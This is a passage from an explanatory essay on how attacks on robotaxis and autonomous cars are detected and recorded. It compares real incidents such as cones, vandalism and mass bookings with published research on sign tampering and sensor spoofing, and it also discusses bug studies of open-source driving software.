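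Comparing records from different cars would help detect tampering with road signs. If all 40 cars that passed a sign last week recognised it, and none has since Tuesday, the sign or its surroundings have probably changed. The company could send someone to look before any sticker comes off. The same check would find a sign that a lorry has bent or a branch has covered. It would be less useful against a signal aimed at one car from the roadside, which leaves nothing behind on the street. An intruder in the car's software might also be able to change the logs.

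Recordings must also be kept until investigators ask for them. TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026) reports that a burglar used a Waymo to get away from a yoga studio in San Francisco in January 2026, and that police still had no suspect six months later. Fikar's Czech report, *Robotaxi pomáhá zlodějům*, explains that Waymo had deleted the video from inside the car by the time police obtained a warrant in April. That was passenger video, not a driving log, and a company would presumably keep the data from a crash, but it may not keep data from near misses. If an attack is discovered months later, investigators can check earlier near misses only if the company kept the files.

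How much we can infer from the lack of publicly known attacks depends on how likely an attack is to be recognised and made public. Suppose tampering has caused five crashes, and each had a 10 percent chance of being recognised and made public. The chance that the public knows of none is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If each crash had a 50 percent chance, it would be only 3 percent. Nobody knows the real figure, but it is hard to argue that it is high when reports have no field for tampering and there is no duty to report near misses.

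### Ordinary bugs leave better records

Far more is known about accidental faults than about attacks, because open-source projects keep a public history of their repairs. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020), Garcia, Feng and colleagues examined 16,851 code changes in Apollo and Autoware and classified 499 bugs by cause and symptom. The causes, which included incorrectly implemented algorithms and wrong settings, did not require an attacker.

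Bugs and attacks come to light in different ways, so finding 499 bugs and only a handful of attacks does not show that bugs are a hundred times more important. Developers record a bug because they have found and fixed it, often before any car has driven with it, while an attack becomes known only if somebody notices it on the road. The bug records also cannot show how often commercial robotaxis fail, since the robotaxis' code is private. They do suggest that an unexplained missed stop is more likely to come from a bug than an attack, so an investigator should look for a bug first but still consider an attack.

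### What attackers do and what researchers test

The interference on record has little in common with most of the published tests:

| Interference | Known cases outside research | Closest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a car with objects | San Francisco, Denver | Needless stops found by Wan and colleagues |
| Vandalism, with or without a passenger | Several cities | None among the studies above |
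| Mass bookings | San Francisco | None among the studies above |
| Remote control of a car | None known to Fiat Chrysler in 2015 | The Jeep demonstration |
| Altered signs and false sensor signals | None in the records above | Most of the research on perception |

Most of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed are white-box, meaning the attacker must know the system's internals. The man in Denver needs only cones, eggs and a Toyota Corolla, which fits the argument by Gilmer and colleagues that attackers will choose crude methods when those work.

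However, the public record would be full of crude attacks even if subtle ones were also happening, because a burning car is much easier to notice than an adversarial pattern. The people in these cases also seem to have wanted to protest, annoy a company or amuse themselves, and stopping the car was enough for that. Someone who wanted to cause a collision or avoid attention would have reason to choose a different method.

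Incidents involving cones and crowds deserve more time in companies' near-term testing than they get. They have already happened, they are cheap to stage on a closed track, and the same tests would show how the car handles badly placed roadworks or a street festival. Tests of altered signs and false signals are still worth running, because a company that waits for the first confirmed case may not recognise it.
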